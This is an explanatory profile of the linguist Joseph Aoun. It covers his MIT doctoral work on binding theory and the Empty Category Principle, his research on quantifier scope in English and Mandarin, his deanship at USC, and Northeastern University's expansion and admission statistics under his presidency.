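# Joseph Aoun: from MIT linguistics to the presidency of Northeastern University

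## What did Joseph Aoun study, and what did the MIT doctorate argue?

Joseph E. Aoun, a Lebanese-born American linguist, has been president of Northeastern University in Boston since August 2006. He is not the Joseph Aoun who became president of Lebanon in January 2025. Before Northeastern, he spent more than two decades at the University of Southern California (USC), as a professor of linguistics and later dean of its largest college. Most people outside linguistics know him for *Robot-Proof: Higher Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017, revised 2024), a book on what universities should teach when machines can do much of the work. Northeastern describes him in its official biography as a renowned scholar in linguistics. His scholarship began with a doctoral thesis on expressions like "each other" and the silent gaps in sentences.

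Aoun was born in Beirut in 1953. He earned a master's degree in oriental languages and literature at Saint Joseph University there in 1975, then a diploma in general and theoretical linguistics at the University of Paris VIII in 1977. He arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1978, according to a 2006 profile in The Huntington News, Northeastern's student newspaper. English was his third language, and he told The Huntington News in September 2026 that he struggled at first. Barry Schein, a classmate, recalled in the same article that Aoun "had a lot to say, and he said it" in the MIT seminars.

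His adviser was Noam Chomsky. Aoun submitted his thesis, *The Formal Nature of Anaphoric Relations* (1981), in November 1981, three years after arriving. MIT's library lists the same work as Aoun (1982), in two volumes and 419 leaves, which is why both dates appear.

### Binding and traces

Chomsky founded generative grammar, which seeks the formal rules by which speakers build and interpret sentences. *A Whig History of Generative Grammar* gives the usual argument for it. Any child raised among speakers of English, Swahili or Basque will learn that language, in much the same way and over much the same time. The knowledge the child acquires covers an unlimited number of sentences. Because a brain is finite, it must hold rules rather than a list. The linguist's job is to state those rules and work out which ones a child has to learn and which are innate.

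The evidence is mostly what native speakers accept and reject. Aoun opens with this pair:

- Possible: John thinks that they like each other.
- Impossible: They think that John likes each other.

The impossible sentence would have a sensible meaning (each of them thinks that John likes the other one), yet English speakers reject it without being taught to. Binding theory is the part of 1980s generative grammar that explains why. "Each other" is an anaphor, an expression that must take its reference from another phrase, its antecedent, and the antecedent has to be nearby. In this sentence, that means inside the embedded clause. The only candidate there is "John", which can't be the antecedent because it refers to one person.

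In the version Chomsky published in 1981, binding theory had three principles. Principle A requires an anaphor, such as "himself" in "John likes himself", to have an antecedent inside its local domain. Principle B bars a pronoun from having an antecedent in that domain, so in "John likes him", "him" cannot be John. Principle C bars a name from having an antecedent at any distance, so in "He expects me to like John", "he" cannot be John. These principles concern only antecedents high enough in the sentence's tree structure to c-command the dependent element, which means roughly that the smallest phrase containing the antecedent also contains that element.

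Binding theory can also apply to traces. In "John was arrested", John is the person arrested, a role that normally belongs to the object of "arrest". Generative linguists therefore assumed that "John" starts out after the verb and moves to the front, leaving behind a silent element called a trace, written *t*, as in "John was arrested *t*". *A (shortish) whig history of GG (part 4)* (2015), by Norbert Hornstein, a linguist who has often worked with Aoun, explains the advantage of treating the trace as an anaphor. If it is one, "John seems likes Mary" is impossible for the same reason as "John believes himself likes Mary". In both, the anaphor sits in a tensed clause with no antecedent inside it. The rule for movement can then be as simple as "move anything anywhere", because binding theory rules out the bad results.

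The trace left by a question word, as in "Who did you see *t*?", is an exception because it acts like a name, not like "himself". "Who did he say Mary kissed *t*?" cannot mean "Which man said that Mary had kissed him?", just as "he" cannot be John in "He said Mary kissed John". Chomsky therefore placed these traces under Principle C. Linguists call them variables because "Who did you see?" means roughly "for which *x* did you see *x*?"

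But Principle C puts no limit on how far a variable may be from its question word, and there clearly are limits. The best-known case goes back to David Perlmutter in 1968, as Erlewine (2017), in *Why the null complementizer is special in complementizer-trace effects*, notes:

- Possible: Who do you think left?
- Impossible: Who do you think that left?
- Possible: Who do you think that John saw?

So adding "that" makes a question ungrammatical if it asks about the subject of the lower clause, but not if it asks about the object. Chomsky added a separate rule to explain this, the Empty Category Principle, which roughly requires a trace either to be the complement of a verb or to have an antecedent very close by. The object trace after "saw" satisfies this rule because it is the verb's complement. The subject trace needs a close antecedent, and "that" blocks the connection between them.

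### Doing without the Empty Category Principle

Aoun wanted to eliminate the Empty Category Principle, partly because it was untidy. For traces like the one in "John was arrested *t*", it required an antecedent, which binding theory already required. The elements that could license a trace (verbs and certain noun phrases, but not nouns or prepositions) also did not form a natural class.

Evidence from French also posed a problem for the assumption that intervening subjects don't affect variables. A French speaker can say the equivalent of "the artist of whom you saw the portrait of Aristotle", where the artist painted it, but not "the man of whom you saw the portrait by Rembrandt", where the man is the sitter. Inside a noun phrase, then, an intervening subject seems to block the dependency, as it does for "each other".

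The proposal distinguishes argument positions, which are those of subjects, objects and other complements, from non-argument positions, which include the front edge of a clause, where question words move. Standard binding theory covered only antecedents in argument positions. Aoun proposed a second family of anaphors, including the trace of "who", whose antecedents are in non-argument positions. Principle A then requires every anaphor in both families to have an antecedent of its own kind inside its domain. A variable also remains name-like, so Principle C still prevents it from having an antecedent in an argument position. Aoun called the result a generalised binding theory.

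Applying it to "who do you think left" requires a definition of "domain". An element's domain is the smallest clause or noun phrase that contains the element, the item that governs it (a verb governs its object, for example) and an "accessible SUBJECT". SUBJECT, in capitals, means the most prominent noun-like element in the clause or noun phrase. In a tensed clause, this is the agreement marking on the verb, not the subject itself. The SUBJECT is accessible to the element if linking the two would break no rule of grammar.

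In "Who do you think *t* left?", the agreement on "left" is already linked to its own subject, the trace, so the agreement counts as accessible. The domain is therefore the lower clause, including its front edge, and the subject trace must have its antecedent there. It has one because "who" stopped at that edge on its way to the front of the sentence and left an intermediate trace. If "that" is added before the subject trace, the intermediate trace has to share the edge with it and, on Aoun's analysis, no longer c-commands the subject position. The subject trace then has no antecedent in its domain, and the sentence is ungrammatical.

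By contrast, "that" makes no difference when the object is questioned, as in "Who do you think that John saw *t*?" If the trace were linked to the agreement on "saw", which is itself linked to "John", then "John" would become the trace's antecedent, which Principle C forbids. That agreement is therefore not accessible to the trace, and by the same reasoning neither is the agreement in the main clause. When an element has no accessible SUBJECT, its domain is the whole sentence. "Who" is at the front of the sentence, so the trace has the antecedent it needs within its domain.

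This is the most attractive step in the thesis. The Empty Category Principle had simply listed two ways for a trace to satisfy it, one suited to objects and one to subjects. In Aoun's account, the difference follows from what counts as a domain. But the account depends heavily on the notion "accessible". Aoun recognized a risk of circularity, since binding principles depend on domains and domains depend on binding principles. He answered that only Principle C enters the definition, and that Principle C never mentions domains. That answer holds, but the notion still needed adjusting from language to language. For instance, the determiner "le" has to count as a SUBJECT in French noun phrases, while English "the" must not.

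Some of the evidence concerns silent movement. Most speakers accept "I don't remember which man said that John saw which woman" but not "I don't remember which man said that which woman saw John". This is the familiar contrast between object and subject after "that", although "which woman" has not visibly moved in either sentence. The explanation, which builds on work by Richard Kayne, is that the phrase moves silently at Logical Form, the level of structure that, in the theory, determines the scope of words such as "every" and "who". Aoun concluded that the binding principles must apply at Logical Form too.

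He also used Logical Form to argue against the Empty Category Principle. Linguists had used that principle to explain why the French "Qui Jean a parlé avec?" ("Who did Jean speak with?") is ungrammatical. But "Jean a parlé avec qui?" is grammatical, and the two sentences have the same Logical Form once "qui" has moved silently, so a rule that applies at that level must exclude both or allow both.

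Italian seemed to pose a problem for every account because "Chi credi che verrà?", literally "Who do you think that will come?", is grammatical. Luigi Rizzi had argued that the Italian question word starts from a position after the verb, where subjects can also appear, so it never crosses "che" from the forbidden position. Aoun accepted this and added that the agreement marking, once attached to the verb, can serve as the non-argument antecedent of the trace. This explanation works, but it is more complex than the one for English.

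That left the traces of ordinary noun phrases. "John is likely to win" is grammatical, but "John is illegal to leave" is not. Binding theory can't rule out the second sentence, because the trace before "to leave" has no governor and therefore no domain. Aoun turned to thematic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event, such as agent or patient. Each argument must have exactly one role, and a moved phrase gets its role through the chain that connects it to its traces. Aoun assumed that the boundary of a full clause breaks a chain. "Likely" takes a reduced clause, so "John" stays connected to "win" and gets a role. "Illegal" takes a full clause, so "John" is cut off from "leave" and gets no role.

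Aoun prints a counterexample from Chomsky: "There is unclear how to be a unicorn in the garden." The sentence is ungrammatical, but the new account appears to allow it, because "there" refers to nothing and needs no role. Aoun replied that the problem is "a unicorn", which gets no grammatical case because it is cut off from "there", and a phrase in a chain without case cannot receive a role. The assumption about clause boundaries is harder to defend. Aoun himself asked what it meant, and in a later chapter he tries to derive it from a general ban on moving anything out of a non-argument position.

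If all this is right, the Empty Category Principle is what Aoun calls "a spurious generalization", because some of its effects are due to binding and others to thematic roles. Michael Brody was trying to derive the principle from binding theory in the same year, but in a different way. In the rest of the thesis, Aoun looks for more members of the new class, including ones that speakers pronounce. His candidates are the negative "personne" in some French dialects, "l'altro" ("the other") in Italian reciprocals, and the English "there" in "there is a tree in the garden".

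Aoun's thesis uses Chomsky's tools throughout, but it removes one of his adviser's own principles. Hornstein told The Huntington News that Chomsky understood Aoun was no acolyte and would "take the general ideas and run with them in his own way." This is a friend's recollection 45 years later, but the thesis supports it.

### What became of generalised binding

Aoun developed the idea quickly after moving to USC, beginning with a conference paper, *A Symmetric Theory of Anaphoric Relations* (1983). *Generalized Binding in Chinese* (1984) applied the theory to a language that leaves its question words in place. *Bound Pronouns in Chinese* (1985) examined pronouns whose reference depends on a phrase like "everyone", a step towards the later research on quantifier scope. Two books, *A Grammar of Anaphora* (1985) and *Generalized Binding* (1986), set out the full system.

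Jean-Roger Vergnaud, a prominent syntactician, told The Huntington News in 2006 that Aoun was "definitely in the top tier" of the field. Vergnaud was not a neutral judge, since he was Aoun's colleague at USC. Aoun also thanks him in the thesis and uses his intuitions for some of its French data.

The proposal did not prevail. Chomsky kept the Empty Category Principle and rebuilt it in *Barriers* (1986). Even Hornstein, a close collaborator of Aoun's, lists the principle as a normal component of the theory in his history of the period, and he describes how binding and movement came together without mentioning generalised binding.

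The facts about "that" also turned out to be more complicated than either account allowed. Many speakers accept "Who do you think that, for all intents and purposes, is the winner?" On Aoun's analysis, adding an adverbial phrase after "that" should not make the sentence acceptable, since the intermediate trace is still beside "that" at the edge of the clause. The Empty Category Principle does not obviously explain why the phrase helps either.

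From the early 1990s, Chomsky's minimalist programme aimed to pare down the theory, and it dropped government, on which Aoun's domains depended. According to *A (shortish) whig history of GG (part 4)*, the aim of simplifying and unifying the rules survived, as did the idea that movement must not destroy information, though current theory no longer needs traces to express that idea. Aoun had used binding to explain what movement may do. In a dissertation that Hornstein supervised, Drummond (2011) went in the opposite direction, deriving the behaviour of pronouns under Principle B from a limit on movement.

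None of these theories has settled the puzzle about "who do you think that left". Erlewine (2017) explains it by how silent words fit into the linear order of a sentence. Pesetsky (2021) observes that in many languages a clause shrinks when its subject moves out of it, and treats the missing "that" as an example.

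## What did Aoun do at the University of Southern California, as professor and as dean?

Aoun joined USC soon after finishing his doctorate and stayed until 2006. For the first decade he was mainly a researcher. He began moving into administration in 1992 but kept publishing, often with Yen-hui Audrey Li, another professor of linguistics at USC. Their main subject was quantifier scope, the order in which speakers interpret words such as "someone" and "everyone" in the same sentence, which affects what the sentence means.

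### Quantifier scope in English and Mandarin

In English, "Someone loves everyone" can mean that one person loves all people, or that everyone has somebody who loves them, though not necessarily the same person. Linguists call the first reading surface scope, because it follows the order of the words, and the second inverse scope. The usual view is that the Mandarin counterpart has only surface scope.

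James Huang had pointed out this difference in 1982. He assumed that scope normally follows the visible structure of the sentence, and he added a rule specific to English that let the object take scope over the subject. Aoun and Li wanted to avoid language-specific rules. In *Scope and Constituency* (1989), they proposed that English and Mandarin follow the same principles of scope and differ only in how they build the subject of a sentence.

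Their starting point was a proposal by Robert May that quantifiers move silently at Logical Form and leave a variable behind, much as question words do. They also assumed that an English subject starts out inside the verb phrase and moves up to its visible position, leaving a trace. A Mandarin subject, they argued, never makes that move. If we leave out the traces that make no difference, the Logical Forms look like this, with numbers matching each trace to its phrase:

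- English: someone₁ [everyone₂ [*t*₁ loves *t*₂]]
- Mandarin: someone₁ [everyone₂ [loves *t*₂]]

*Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, a survey of the field, gives the two principles that turn these structures into meanings. Under the Scope Principle, one quantifier has scope over another if it c-commands any member of the other's chain, meaning the moved phrase or one of its traces. "Someone" c-commands "everyone" in both languages, so both have the surface reading. English also has the inverse reading because "everyone" c-commands the lower trace of "someone", which is absent in Mandarin.

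The Minimal Binding Requirement prevents "everyone" in Mandarin from moving further, to a position above "someone". Under this requirement, a variable's binder must be the nearest element in a non-argument position that could bind it. If "everyone" moved past "someone", the nearest candidate to bind the variable of "everyone" would be "someone", which is the wrong quantifier. In English, the lower trace of "someone" is exempt because ordinary subject movement left it, so it isn't a variable.

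The theory also explains why scope can be rigid in one construction and flexible in another within the same language. A Mandarin passive like "two clues were found by everyone" has both readings, although the active sentence has only one, because the subject of a passive starts out as the object and leaves a trace in the verb phrase. In English, "John assigned someone every problem" has only the reading in which one person gets all the problems. Aoun and Li argued that "someone" has no lower trace here, just like the subject of a Mandarin active sentence. This variation would be odd if scope were simply a setting that differed between English and Mandarin.

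Aoun and Li's theory had gaps, though. They said that the Mandarin verb phrase is a barrier that stops subjects from leaving it, but Norbert Hornstein asked why the same barrier does not stop the object from leaving in a passive. The theory also had trouble with questions. "What did everyone buy for Max?" can be answered with one thing or with a list of who bought what, while "Who bought everything for Max?" cannot be answered with a list. The theory allows both readings of the first question because Principle C, the ban on giving a name-like element an antecedent in an argument position, stops "everyone" from counting as a possible binder for the trace of "what". But Eddy Ruys noticed that the theory wrongly predicts that the second question is ambiguous too.

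Aoun and Li revised the theory in *Syntax of Scope* (1993), which compares quantifiers and question words in English and Mandarin and extends the analysis to Japanese in its last chapter. One reason was a kind of sentence Aoun had noticed in 1981, such as "Someone seems to himself to have attended every rally." This can only be about one person who went to all the rallies. But "someone" has left a trace in the lower clause, underneath "every rally", so the 1989 principle also allows the inverse reading.

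The revised Scope Principle counts only the links of a chain in non-argument positions, so the traces of ordinary noun-phrase movement no longer affect scope. In the rally sentence, "someone" can now take narrow scope only by moving back into the lower clause at Logical Form, which would violate binding theory by leaving "himself" without an antecedent.

The contrast in "Someone loves everyone" then needs a new explanation, and the Minimal Binding Requirement provides most of it. A quantifier has to leave a position that receives a thematic role. An English subject has already left that position, so its quantifier can stay with the noun phrase while "everyone" moves past it to the front of the clause. A Mandarin subject is still in that position, so its quantifier must move to a non-argument position, where it blocks the path of "everyone".

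Both versions depend on the claim that Mandarin subjects stay where they start, and the explanation fails if they move as English subjects do. Linguists disagree about whether they move, and word order provides little evidence either way, because a subject that moved a short distance up the tree would usually still come before the verb.

Still, this work had more influence than generalised binding did. Szabolcsi (1999), in *The Syntax of Scope*, credits Aoun and Li with the idea that a sentence can be ambiguous because speakers may interpret a quantifier at different links of its chain. Hornstein took up that idea in 1995 but dropped the silent quantifier movement that Aoun and Li had relied on. In his account, noun phrases move only to get grammatical case, and the resulting chains are enough to determine scope.

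### The dispute in *Language* and later experiments

In 1999 Susumu Kuno, Ken-ichi Takami and Wu attacked the theory in *Language*, the journal of the Linguistic Society of America. They argued that it wrongly predicted which sentences are grammatical and which are ambiguous in English, Mandarin and Japanese. They proposed replacing it with what they called an expert system, a computing term for a program that combines many rules to reach a decision. Theirs combined syntactic and other factors to rank a sentence's possible readings from strong to weak, whereas Aoun and Li's principles only allow or exclude a reading.

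Aoun and Li (2000), in *Scope, structure, and expert systems*, replied that the supposed errors came from assumptions they had never made. They also found the expert system hard to apply, both within one language and across several, and unable to handle differences between speakers. Their most interesting objection was that it missed connections between scope and other parts of grammar, such as binding, which a structural theory explains without extra rules.

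An earlier paper, *Minimal disjointness* (Aoun and Li 1990), gives an idea of what such a connection might look like. The Mandarin for "Everyone said that he got the prize" cannot mean that each person claimed to have won, but if "got" becomes "would get", "he" can refer to each person. Aoun and Li explain this by requiring a pronoun to be free of the nearest binder in a non-argument position. "Everyone" is normally that binder, so it can't be the antecedent. But the word for "would" moves silently at Logical Form to a position between "everyone" and the pronoun. It then becomes the nearest binder, which leaves "everyone" free to bind the pronoun. A "will" in a higher clause, as in "I will know that everyone said that he got the prize", doesn't help, because it doesn't come between them.

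So the silent movement that determines scope also affects what pronouns can mean, which no one would expect from a ranking of readings. The same paper shows how delicate the evidence can be, since only some speakers notice an improvement when the intervening phrase is a quantifier, as in "Everyone said to two people that he got the prize".

Kuno and Takami (2001) answered the criticisms in *Discussion Note* and stood by the 1999 article. Aoun and Li did not give way either. An earlier point by Szabolcsi favours Kuno's side: syntactic theories of scope had mostly dealt with "every" and "some" and hardly considered that different quantifiers behave differently. Aoun and Li could point to explanations that went beyond scope.

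All of this rested on the judgements of linguists and the speakers they consulted. Scontras, Tsai and colleagues tested the basic claim about Mandarin experimentally in *Chinese Scope*. Zhou and Gao (2009) had reported that Mandarin speakers do accept inverse scope, but used sentences like "Every robber robbed a bank". If all the robbers robbed the same bank, that sentence is also true on the surface reading, so accepting it doesn't show that speakers get the inverse one.

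Scontras and colleagues therefore needed sentences with the quantifiers the other way round, such as "A shark attacked every pirate". Participants heard a recording, looked at a picture and judged the sentence true or false. In the crucial pictures, a different shark attacked each pirate, so the sentence was true only on the inverse reading. None of the 19 native Mandarin speakers in the analysis ever answered "true" for these pictures. Among the English speakers, the rate of "true" answers for the equivalent sentence was 56%.

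The comparison is imperfect. The Mandarin word for "a" also means "one", and the Mandarin sentence has to begin with a word meaning "there is". When the English sentence began with "One shark", acceptance fell to 28%. When it was "There is one shark that attacked every pirate", the closest match to the Mandarin, acceptance fell to 11%. Mandarin speakers also accepted "Every shark attacked a pirate" only 25% of the time when all the sharks attacked the same pirate, although the sentence is then true on either reading. Something other than grammar must therefore explain some of their "false" answers.

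Even so, a result of zero fits Aoun and Li's claim about simple sentences much better than Zhou and Gao's. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) still cites Aoun and Li for what it calls the prevailing view of Mandarin. The English results are harder for a purely structural theory to explain, because replacing "a" with "one" halved acceptance without changing the sentence's structure. Kuno's approach allows for effects like that.

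A later claim by Aoun and Li held up less well. In *Essays on the Representational and Derivational Nature of Grammar* (2003), they said that in Mandarin phrases like "the three books that everyone will read", everyone must be reading the same three books if the relative clause contains the particle *dou* ("all"). They concluded that a phrase with a quantifier, such as "three books", cannot be interpreted inside the relative clause, although a plain noun phrase can.

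In *An experimental approach to the reconstruction of the head quantifier phrase*, Chen (2024) tested this with stories about characters from the novel *Journey to the West*. In one, three teachers each taste two portions of chocolate, but not the same two. Participants judged a sentence about the two portions of chocolate that every teacher tasted. All 15 speakers in the final analysis accepted all eight sentences with *dou* and all eight without it. The sample is small, but the result is clear, and it removes the evidence for treating the two kinds of phrase differently.

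Aoun published one more linguistics book, *The Syntax of Arabic* (2010), while he was president of Northeastern. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page *Joseph E. Aoun* lists it among his main works. The academy also elected him in 2010, under "Educational and Academic Leadership" rather than linguistics.

The Huntington News reported in 2006 that he had written seven books before taking on administrative roles in 1993. That doesn't fit the known dates, since his two books on binding came out in the mid-1980s and *Syntax of Scope* followed only in May 1993. The newspaper also gives seven as his total up to 2006, which would exclude the 2003 book if he had written all seven before 1993.

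### Dean of the college

Aoun became president of USC's academic senate in 1992. He was then dean of faculty in the College of Letters, Arts and Sciences, and became dean of the whole college in 2000. The college was the university's largest division, but USC's leaders considered it weak beside the professional schools, according to the Los Angeles Times article *USC Spends Big to Boost a Weak Academic Link* (March 2004). In the U.S. News & World Report rankings, USC's film school tied for first in the country and its engineering school came eighth, while the university as a whole was 30th, four places behind its rival UCLA.

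Aoun responded by recruiting faculty. In September 2002, USC announced a plan to spend $100 million on about 100 new professors for the college, many of them well known. The money came from a university-wide campaign that had raised $2.85 billion. By March 2004, Aoun said, the college had made about half of the hires.

Aoun wanted people whose research crossed departments, because he believed the exciting discoveries were happening "at the intersections of fields". His example was computational biology, which uses computers to study systems such as the brain and the immune system. Susan Forsburg, a molecular biologist at the Salk Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that she chose USC partly to work closely with computational biologists. William Deverell, a historian of the American West, came from Caltech to set up an institute with the Huntington Library. Jean-Roger Vergnaud, Aoun's colleague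 in linguistics, thought their field had prepared Aoun for this because it already draws on cognitive science and computer science.

The best-known recruit was Scott Soames, a philosopher of language who had spent more than 20 years at Princeton. Soames admitted that USC's philosophy department was no match for Princeton's but liked the idea of helping to build one that was. He was also about to marry, wanted a new start, and had visited Los Angeles in the winter. Aoun also took a personal interest in recruits. Todd Sandler, a professor of international relations and economics, told The Huntington News that when Aoun phoned his home, he would talk to Sandler's 11-year-old son before asking for Sandler.

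Aoun also started a drive to raise $400 million for the college over ten years. In his farewell letter to the faculty in 2006, he wrote that annual fundraising had risen from a historical average of $18 million to $40 million in 2005, and that research funding from outside sponsors had grown by more than half in six years. By his figures, fundraising in 2005 matched the yearly average the drive needed. But the university had just completed a record campaign, and the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to him.

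During the same period, the Shoah Foundation, which holds video testimony from Holocaust survivors, became part of the college. Aoun also arranged for graduate students in art history to work with the Getty's collection.

David Kirp, a professor at Berkeley, criticized the hiring plan in The New York Times in October 2003. He argued that famous professors owe their standing to what they write, not to how they teach, so "their main loyalty isn't to their students or their institution". The newspaper did not print Aoun's reply, but USC's student paper reported it. Aoun insisted that the new professors had to teach undergraduates and said that some deals had fallen through over this. After USC sent Kirp an explanation of its process, he said he believed the university could make the plan work. Aoun's reply answers the objection in principle, but settling it would require a count of how many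 undergraduates the new professors taught, which neither man offered.

Judith Stacey, a professor of sociology and gender studies who was leaving for New York University, told the Los Angeles Times that USC had invested heavily in history, English and economics while keeping her own field "on a diet", which made it hard to attract the best graduate students. Aoun replied that the college had just hired two sociologists from the University of Wisconsin. That shows it had not abandoned sociology, but two out of about 50 is a weak answer to her complaint.

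Patrick Callan, who ran a think tank on higher education policy, worried that universities would raise costs for everyone by hiring away each other's stars. He accepted that USC might still gain if its stars attracted talented younger scholars. Aoun said that salaries had not been the main attraction and that he would not pay newcomers on a higher scale than existing staff. But he was offering raises and, in many cases, help with housing, so Callan's concern about costs still applied.

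Few other universities were trying anything similar. Ronald Ehrenberg, an expert on the economics of higher education at Cornell, mentioned Northeastern to the Los Angeles Times as one example. It had recently announced its own $75 million hiring effort. He thought USC could reach the top tier but Northeastern could not. Aoun left USC to run Northeastern two years later.

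## How has Northeastern University changed under Aoun since 2006?

On June 1, 2006, Northeastern's trustees announced that Aoun would be the university's seventh president. They had chosen him from three finalists, as Babcock and Heinz reported in *USC dean to be NU president*, and they praised his academic ideas and his fundraising. After a decade of putting up buildings and making the university better known, they also wanted more attention to academic work. In Boston Magazine's *How to Game the College Rankings* (2014), Aoun says the trustees were looking for people from large private universities that had "moved up in the trajectory". USC had risen eight places in the U.S. News rankings while he was dean.

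Northeastern was already rising when Aoun arrived. In the early 1990s it had been a commuter school in financial trouble, and its president had cut 875 jobs. Richard Freeland, who took over in 1996, decided that its survival depended on its U.S. News ranking, which was then 162nd. Tuition was high, and he told the reporter Max Kutner that without a better ranking, students would go to the public university across town, according to WBUR's *How Northeastern Cracked The Code To The U.S. News College Ranking System* (2014). Freeland's staff worked out the magazine's formula. It rewarded classes of under 20 students, for example, so Northeastern capped many at 19. Freeland also built dormitories, because students who live on campus are more likely to stay enrolled. The day after he retired in August 2006, he heard that Northeastern had reached 98th.

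### Co-op and the campus network

Northeastern's most distinctive feature, its co-op programme, dates from 1909, when the engineering college began combining classroom study with paid work. The other colleges followed. Co-op students alternate between study and full-time work for an employer. Under a calendar that Northeastern drew up in 2000, a typical five-year degree had seven semesters of courses, two summer sessions and three 26-week placements, which would give students a year and a half of full-time experience. Freeland thought students had been left to work out for themselves how their jobs related to their courses, so he planned to move co-op staff into the colleges.

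Aoun wanted to extend co-op abroad and make it part of a broader approach he calls experiential learning, which combines study with work, research or service outside the classroom. At his first press conference he said that the "traditional dichotomy between study and practice is not working anymore". The university says it went abroad because graduates will live and work in a globalized world. There was also a commercial reason. Rich D'Amore, a former chair of the trustees, told The Huntington News that universities have to "pick a lane" to survive and that Northeastern owns the experiential one.

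Northeastern University's *2025 Institutional Accomplishments* (2025) reports 14,197 co-op placements, up from 6,301 in 2006, and experiential learning in 152 countries, up from 60. The placement figures include graduate students, so some of the increase may come from larger master's programmes. The country figures do not show how many students go abroad.

Aoun also increased the share of international students, who made up about 9% of the student body in 2005 and close to 40% in 2023. "Globalization starts at home," he told The Huntington News. The increase also helped the budget, since foreign students cannot get federal aid and tend to pay full tuition. But it left Northeastern exposed to changes in immigration policy. In spring 2025 the federal government revoked the visas of more than 40 students and recent graduates, though it later restored them. In July 2026 it announced a four-year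 limit on foreign students' stays, though many doctorates take longer. Ken Henderson, the university's chancellor, said Northeastern felt "pretty comfortable" that it could accommodate the new limit.

The first of the new campuses opened in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2011. Others followed in cities including Seattle and Toronto, mostly for graduate students. Officially, Northeastern opened them because regional employers needed skilled people. Henry Nasella, then chair of the trustees, gave Boston Magazine another reason, saying the satellite campuses and online courses were "very profitable". Northeastern later added undergraduate campuses, partly by taking over Mills College in Oakland, California, and Marymount Manhattan College in New York. The university now counts 14 campuses, including Boston and a marine science centre in Nahant, Massachusetts, that opened in 1967.

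As American colleges run short of students, Aoun increasingly presents Northeastern's campus network as protection against the shortage. In *Experiential learning, global opportunities set Northeastern apart, President Aoun tells Faculty Senate*, from Northeastern Global News, he points to mergers and closures elsewhere and argues that Northeastern can attract students because they can move between its campuses. He says no other university has comprehensive campuses on both coasts. A 2026 Harvard Business School case study calls the network a potential "new model" for higher education, according to The Huntington News.

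Some people who work in the network are less satisfied. Northeastern's *GEC Final Report FY25 26* (2026), by a faculty committee on global education, finds that the campuses "do not yet fully address" the president's vision of mobility for undergraduates. The committee was still looking for ways to fund joint research and teaching between campuses 15 years after the Charlotte campus opened. This is a serious gap because mobility is Aoun's main argument for the network.

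Students have complained about being offered places in programmes they did not apply for. In The Huntington News' *Northeastern acceptance rate drops to 5.6% after record number of applications*, John Kuropatkin, who grew up in Boston and wanted to study there, describes an offer to spend his first year in London, which he had not applied for, as an "ultimatum". A university spokesperson called the different entry points a strength and mentioned the London and Oakland campuses when asked about overcrowding in Boston, where Northeastern was housing 854 students in a Sheraton hotel. Zoe MacDiarmid, a student editor, wrote in The Huntington News in 2024 that it was hard to read about expansion elsewhere while her classmates squeezed into "forced doubles, triples and even quadruples".

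### Research, football and the Roux Institute

On the day of his appointment, Aoun repeatedly called students "knowledge creators" and said they should contribute at the top of their fields while still undergraduates. That requires professors who do research. He hired heavily and across departments, as he had at USC. Northeastern University's *About GLS* reports 1,024 tenured and tenure-track hires since 2006, and 243 faculty members with appointments in more than one discipline. In 2015 Northeastern became an R1 university, the top category for research activity in the standard American classification.

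Aoun and the trustees ended the football programme in November 2009, after the team had won 8 games and lost 26 over three seasons. Attendance was falling, and competing for better players would have cost a great deal. The savings helped pay for a science and engineering building that opened in 2017. Aoun later said that other university presidents kept calling to ask how he had done it without enraging the alumni.

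The Roux Institute began when Dave Roux, a technology entrepreneur, looked for a university to set up an institute for technology, life sciences and AI in Maine, his home state. Many universities turned him down or wanted the money for programmes they already had. Aoun accepted the proposal unchanged, and Roux says it suited Aoun's ideas about how AI would change higher education. In 2020 Roux gave $100 million, five times what Northeastern had raised from all its donors in 2006. The university broke ground on a permanent campus for the institute on the Portland waterfront in September 2024.

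### How much of the rise is Aoun's doing?

The growth figures all come from Northeastern. The university gave The Huntington News the figures in the first and last columns below for the newspaper's September 2026 profile of Aoun. The 2019 figures are from Northeastern's *Enrollment* page and News@Northeastern's *Northeastern University responds to misleading Boston Globe Ideas story by Max Kutner* (2019).

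| | When Aoun arrived | 2019 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 45% | 18.1% | 6.2% (Boston only) |
| Undergraduate applications | just over 30,000 (2007) | 62,263 | 105,190 (2025) |
| External research funds | $48.7 million | $160.3 million | $267.1 million |

Research awards have fallen since peaking at $296.3 million in 2023–24, and the Boston admission rate has risen since autumn 2024, when it was 5.2% for entering students.

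The admission rate is the least reliable measure of the three. Between 2019 and 2023, applications rose by half, but offers also fell by half, from 11,240 to about 5,400 (5.6% of 96,327 applications). If Northeastern had made as many offers in 2023 as in 2019, its rate would have been about 12%.

Northeastern's 5.2% admission rate may be low partly because more people now accept their offers. But the university also admits many students by other routes. Some spend their first semester abroad through a programme called N.U.in, and others their first year in London, Oakland or New York before moving to Boston. The Huntington News' *Northeastern is more selective than it has ever been* reports that thousands came in by such routes in 2024, and that the rate excluded them all. The university replied that calculating the rate this way is normal in higher education, though few universities exclude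 so many students.

*Northeastern Invests Record $525 Million in Financial Aid* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports 106,300 applicants and 7,200 new undergraduates across all locations. The overall admission rate would be 6.8% even if every admitted student had enrolled. In 2023, about half of those admitted to Boston enrolled. If the same is true across all routes, Northeastern now admits roughly 14% of its applicants. The university is still far more selective than in 2006, but this rate is higher than the Ivy League-level one it advertises.

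Applications to Northeastern have also grown for reasons that have little to do with Aoun. Students across the country are applying to more colleges, helped by the Common Application, an online form that hundreds of colleges accept. Northeastern joined it under Freeland. First-year applications through the form rose 6% in the 2023–24 cycle alone. Northeastern also requires no extra essay and has made test scores optional, so applying there too takes little extra effort. But its applications have more than tripled since 2007, and the national rise is unlikely to explain all of that growth.

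Boston Magazine argued in 2014 that Aoun was still trying to raise Northeastern's U.S. News ranking, as Freeland had before him. Admissions staff had orders to increase applications at home and abroad, and in 2009 Northeastern stopped requiring SAT scores from students at international high schools. The N.U.in program, which began in 2007, took students with lower grades and scores and brought them to Boston in the spring. U.S. News collected no data on spring entrants, so these students could not lower Northeastern's averages. Brian Kelly, the editor of U.S. News, conceded that this was possibly "a gaming window".

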